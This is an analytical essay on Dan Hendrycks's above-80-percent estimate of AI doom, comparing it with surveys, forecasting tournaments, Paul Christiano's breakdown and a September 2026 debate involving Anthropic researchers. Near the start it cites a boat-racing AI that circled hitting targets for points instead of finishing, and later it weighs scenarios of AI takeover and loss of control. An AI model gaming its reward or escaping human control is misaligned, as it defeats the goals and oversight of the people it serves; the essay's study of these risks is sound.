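Hendrycks doesn't analyse contracts, so Cowen's complaint is fair. But Hendrycks's argument that humans will soon have little to offer in return for favours applies to contracts too, and Cowen claims only that contracts would work for "some while". Hendrycks also discusses rewards that backfire. In one of his stories, a dog in Paris got a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine and began pushing children in. In another, people in colonial Delhi bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Cowen dismisses these as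 oddities and thinks the cobra story is probably false. The July version of the paper has a better example, in which an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same three targets and never finished the race.

### Announcing the number

Cowen's last question is about Hendrycks's conduct. He asks how solid a model should be before its author announces such a figure, and which professionally validated method of communicating risk Hendrycks was following.

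Hendrycks could reasonably have answered that he was reporting a belief, not the output of a model. If he thought the chance of doom was above 80 percent, keeping quiet would also have misled people, especially as he was asking governments to act. Under Cowen's standard, optimists would have to keep quiet too, because they have no validated model either.

A director's number carries more weight than a private person's, and readers may assume that research supports it. The UN's climate panel deals with this by stating separately how likely it thinks an outcome is and how good the evidence is. Hendrycks could have done something similar by saying, in a sentence or two, what he meant by doom and that the figure was a personal judgement, but his surviving words include neither statement.

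New Savanna was harsher than Cowen and treated the fear of AI doom as a religious movement, like earlier ones that expected the end of the world. That might help explain why some people believe doom is coming, but it doesn't answer any of Hendrycks's arguments.

Cowen jokingly ended by asking, "may I talk you down to 79% chance of doom?" Going from 80 to 79 percent would lower the odds only from 4 to 1 to about 3.8 to 1. There is no known reply from Hendrycks.

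## How the figure compares with other estimates

Cowen joked about talking Hendrycks down to 79 percent. Most people who published an estimate in early 2023 gave a much lower figure than Hendrycks did, including many who worked on AI risk full time.

In March of that year, the blogger Scott Alexander collected estimates from people who took the risk seriously. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2 percent and the philosopher William MacAskill 3. Paul Christiano gave 10 to 20, the forecaster Eli Lifland 35, and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy 50, though on a somewhat different question. Yudkowsky gave more than 90. Alexander's own estimate was about 33 percent, and he put the average person working on AI alignment at about 30.

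Alexander warned that his list made it look as though nobody but Yudkowsky went above 50 percent. He wrote that this was wrong, but that he couldn't think of other famous pessimists who had published a number. Hendrycks, whose estimate was near the top of the range, would have been one example. Another would have been Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote in an online comment in 2023 that doom was 70 percent likely and that anyone below about 20 percent was being very unreasonable.

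The table gives the outcome, period and condition behind each number, where anyone recorded them.

| Who | Estimate | Date | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | June–October 2022 | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | None |
| Scott Aaronson | 2% | By March 2023 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| William MacAskill | 3% | By March 2023 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
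| AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Autumn 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | None |
| Paul Christiano | 20% | April 2023 | Most humans die | Ten years from powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Eli Lifland | 35% | By March 2023 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Ten years from powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
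| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | By March 2023 | A related question | Not given | Not given |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | 2023 | "AI doom" | Not given | Not given |
| Dan Hendrycks | Above 80% | Early 2023 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 90% | By March 2023 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

### Surveys and tournaments

Alexander's list covers people already known for their opinions on AI risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a wider sample of 2,778 researchers, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading venues. The survey took place in autumn 2023, some months after Hendrycks gave his figure.

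The team wrote three versions of the question about extinction and gave each respondent only one. In the usually quoted version, 655 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years. Their median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 14.4 percent. Another 1,321 answered without the time limit, and their mean was 16.2 percent, with the same median. The remaining 661 considered only disasters caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their mean was 19.4 percent and their median 10.

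This outcome is broad enough to include the second-class status that Hendrycks feared for humans, so different definitions can't explain much of the gap. A median of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19, and his odds of at least 4 to 1 are at least 76 times as high. On a related question about the long-run effects of AI, only one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25 percent or more.

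The answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet respondents gave it a higher average probability. In the question about long-run effects, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. If anything, that assumption should raise the risk, but the mean probability for extremely bad outcomes was only 9 percent.

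Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds of rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did.

Survey results also depend on who answers, and only 15 percent of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that many of them knew little about the core ideas of AI safety. A pessimist could use this to discount the median of 5 percent. In Grace's survey, people who had thought more about AI risk did tend to give higher numbers. Thinking about the risk may make people worry, but people who already worry may also think about it more.

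People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can give very different answers from those in Grace's survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event whose audience answered a question adapted from that survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The paper attributes the difference mainly to who attended, but also to changes in wording, preset answer ranges, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

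Some of the lowest estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to Hadshar, who wrote up results with the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading others. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the highest median for any group was 4.75 percent, from general experts on existential risk.

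The question about extinction left out futures in which people survive under AI rule, which must explain part of the gap with Hendrycks's estimate. It can hardly explain all of it, because his odds are about a thousand times those of the median superforecaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during the tournament. Readers who commented on the announcement noticed that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were hardly a neutral sample of their fields, since about 42 percent had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

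The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12 percent. Even the worried side's estimate was only as high as the one Hendrycks had given two years before his 2023 statement.

Past accuracy doesn't settle the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 short-range questions that had answers by mid-2025. The most and least worried participants had also agreed on many of the short-range questions, so the answers can't show which group is right about extinction.

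### One person, several numbers

Christiano's estimates are the best example of how much a single number can leave out. On a podcast in spring 2023, he said there might be a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, but he also gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that ends with many or most people dead. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50 percent figure in its headline.

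Christiano then published a breakdown, partly because people had misunderstood him. He gave a 22 percent chance that AI would eventually take over from humans. He added 9 percent for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15 percent for humanity ruining its prospects without a takeover or mass death, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia. These add up to his 46 percent for an irreversibly spoiled future. His 20 percent for most humans dying is that 9 percent plus 11 percent for takeovers that kill most people, so most people survive in half of his takeover scenarios.

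He warned that his answer might be 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 percent the next. Wikipedia's table lists his estimate as simply 50 percent, dated 3 May 2023. His breakdown, from six days earlier, appears only in a footnote.

The gap between Hendrycks's estimate and Christiano's depends on what Hendrycks meant by doom. If he meant that most people would die, Christiano's comparable figure is 20 percent, and Hendrycks's odds are at least sixteen times as high. If he meant any permanent loss of humanity's potential, Christiano's comparable figure is 46 percent, and Hendrycks's odds are at least about 4.7 times as high.

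In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton's own impression was that the risk was above 50 percent, but he put it at 10 to 20 percent after allowing for other people's views. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the higher figure and Axios the lower. It is unclear whether Hendrycks made a similar allowance.

The conditions attached to an estimate make as much difference. In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio put the probability of a catastrophe at about 20 percent. His reasoning included a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or its users would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. If he had assumed that AI would reach human-level abilities, he might have answered 50 percent without being any more worried.

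If Hendrycks's estimate was unconditional, it had to include the chance that nobody builds a dangerous enough AI:

P(doom) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it)

An unconditional estimate above 80 percent requires confidence both that someone will build the technology and that it would lead to catastrophe if built. A 90 percent chance of each gives 81 percent. If the chance that someone builds it were only 80 percent, the total would be 80 percent even if catastrophe were certain to follow, just short of Hendrycks's figure.

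Hendrycks's estimate is even harder to reconcile with Grace's survey if it has a deadline. Taken together, Grace's respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047. Someone who accepted that forecast and thought doom required such machines couldn't put the chance of doom by 2047 above 50 percent. Hendrycks may have expected powerful AI much sooner, or thought that weaker AI could be enough, as in his bioterrorism scenario. He may also have had no deadline in mind.

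### The argument of September 2026

For three years, most of the people arguing about p(doom) already knew the term. The debate reached a wider audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" the technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, and Axios reported that his thread drew more than 110 million views.

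Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Some people called this a public relations disaster, while others suspected marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

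*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". He expected that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, they would permanently lose control of it, and most people could then die.

In October the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, estimated a 50 percent chance of doom if someone creates superintelligence. If he thought there was an 80 percent chance of someone creating it, his overall estimate would be at least 40 percent.

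Hubinger's "above 10" and Hendrycks's "above 80" measure different things, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more optimistic. Someone might give superintelligence a 60 percent chance of arriving within ten years and an 85 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, and expect a quarter of such catastrophes to kill everyone. That person's probability of extinction within the decade would be 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 13 percent. They could agree with Hubinger and still answer "above 80" when asked how likely superintelligence would be to cause a catastrophe.

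Public discussion quickly blurred these details. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" but then restates his estimate as the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, only a little over 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030.

Her table of five famous estimates also lists Hendrycks at ">80%", without a date. It places him between Elon Musk, at 10 to 30 percent, and Yudkowsky, at above 95 percent. A reader in September 2026 would naturally take Hendrycks's number as his current view, though it was about three and a half years old. In the same week, Axios wrote that the circumstances behind such estimates had changed dramatically in a single year.

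### Whether to give a number at all

The September argument revived an old complaint that p(doom) only looks like a measurement. Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that, with no past cases to count, averaging many hunches doesn't turn them into data. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10 percent, most people assume it is an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting such events. Cowen had raised the same worry about Hendrycks in 2023.

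In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what such estimates are for. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, taught forecasters to define an event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happened. Harford remarks that waiting doesn't work well when the event is human extinction. Even an accurate forecast can address the wrong question. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

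Tetlock is part of a project that partly gets around the problem of waiting. Its AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, down to the loss of a thousand lives, and people can check those forecasts. The same forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Accurate forecasts of small disasters would be some evidence of skill, but weaker evidence about extinction, which could come about in quite a different way.

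Some critics of p(doom) are very worried about AI. Isaac King wrote on LessWrong in January 2024 that people should drop the term because it mixes up different outcomes, puts off ordinary listeners and has become a sign of group membership. He advised saying "it's risky" to a general audience and specifying the event to people who understand probability. Yudkowsky and Soares publish Hendrycks's figure on their book's website but call a single probability "defeatist" and would prefer several, each assuming a different response from society. They also think that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the whole field, so it hardly matters to their argument whether the right figure is 80 percent or 20.

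Shendruk also objects that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing, such as a fraud that used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly a million dollars. This is a reason to give p(doom) less attention, but it has no bearing on whether anyone's estimate is too high.

Defenders reply that ordinary words are no clearer. Someone who says "I'm worried about AI" might put the risk at 2 percent or at 90, and a climate scientist and an AI researcher may both call a risk "high" while meaning very different things. Liron Shapira, who hosts the programme *Doom Debates*, concedes that arguing over 30 or 70 percent is pointless. But more than a third of his guests either reject the question or give an answer like 0.1 percent, and he finds that this often explains what they want governments to do. By that standard, Hendrycks's figure is useful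 even without a definition, because it shows that he considered disaster a serious possibility and favoured acting on it.

The defence works less well for fine comparisons. People know that "worried" is vague and ask what the speaker means. They are more likely to assume that estimates of 70 and 80 percent are directly comparable, which is how they appear in the ranked lists.

After Kokotajlo wrote that doom was 70 percent likely, another commenter recalled him saying 85 percent shortly before and asked what had changed. Kokotajlo answered that Hinton and Bengio had spoken out, that the public had taken the warnings better than he expected, and that the big laboratories were admitting the danger and calling for regulation. He had already expected companies to race, so the new rush into AI didn't make him more pessimistic. Hendrycks is not known to have given a similar explanation for his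 own estimate.
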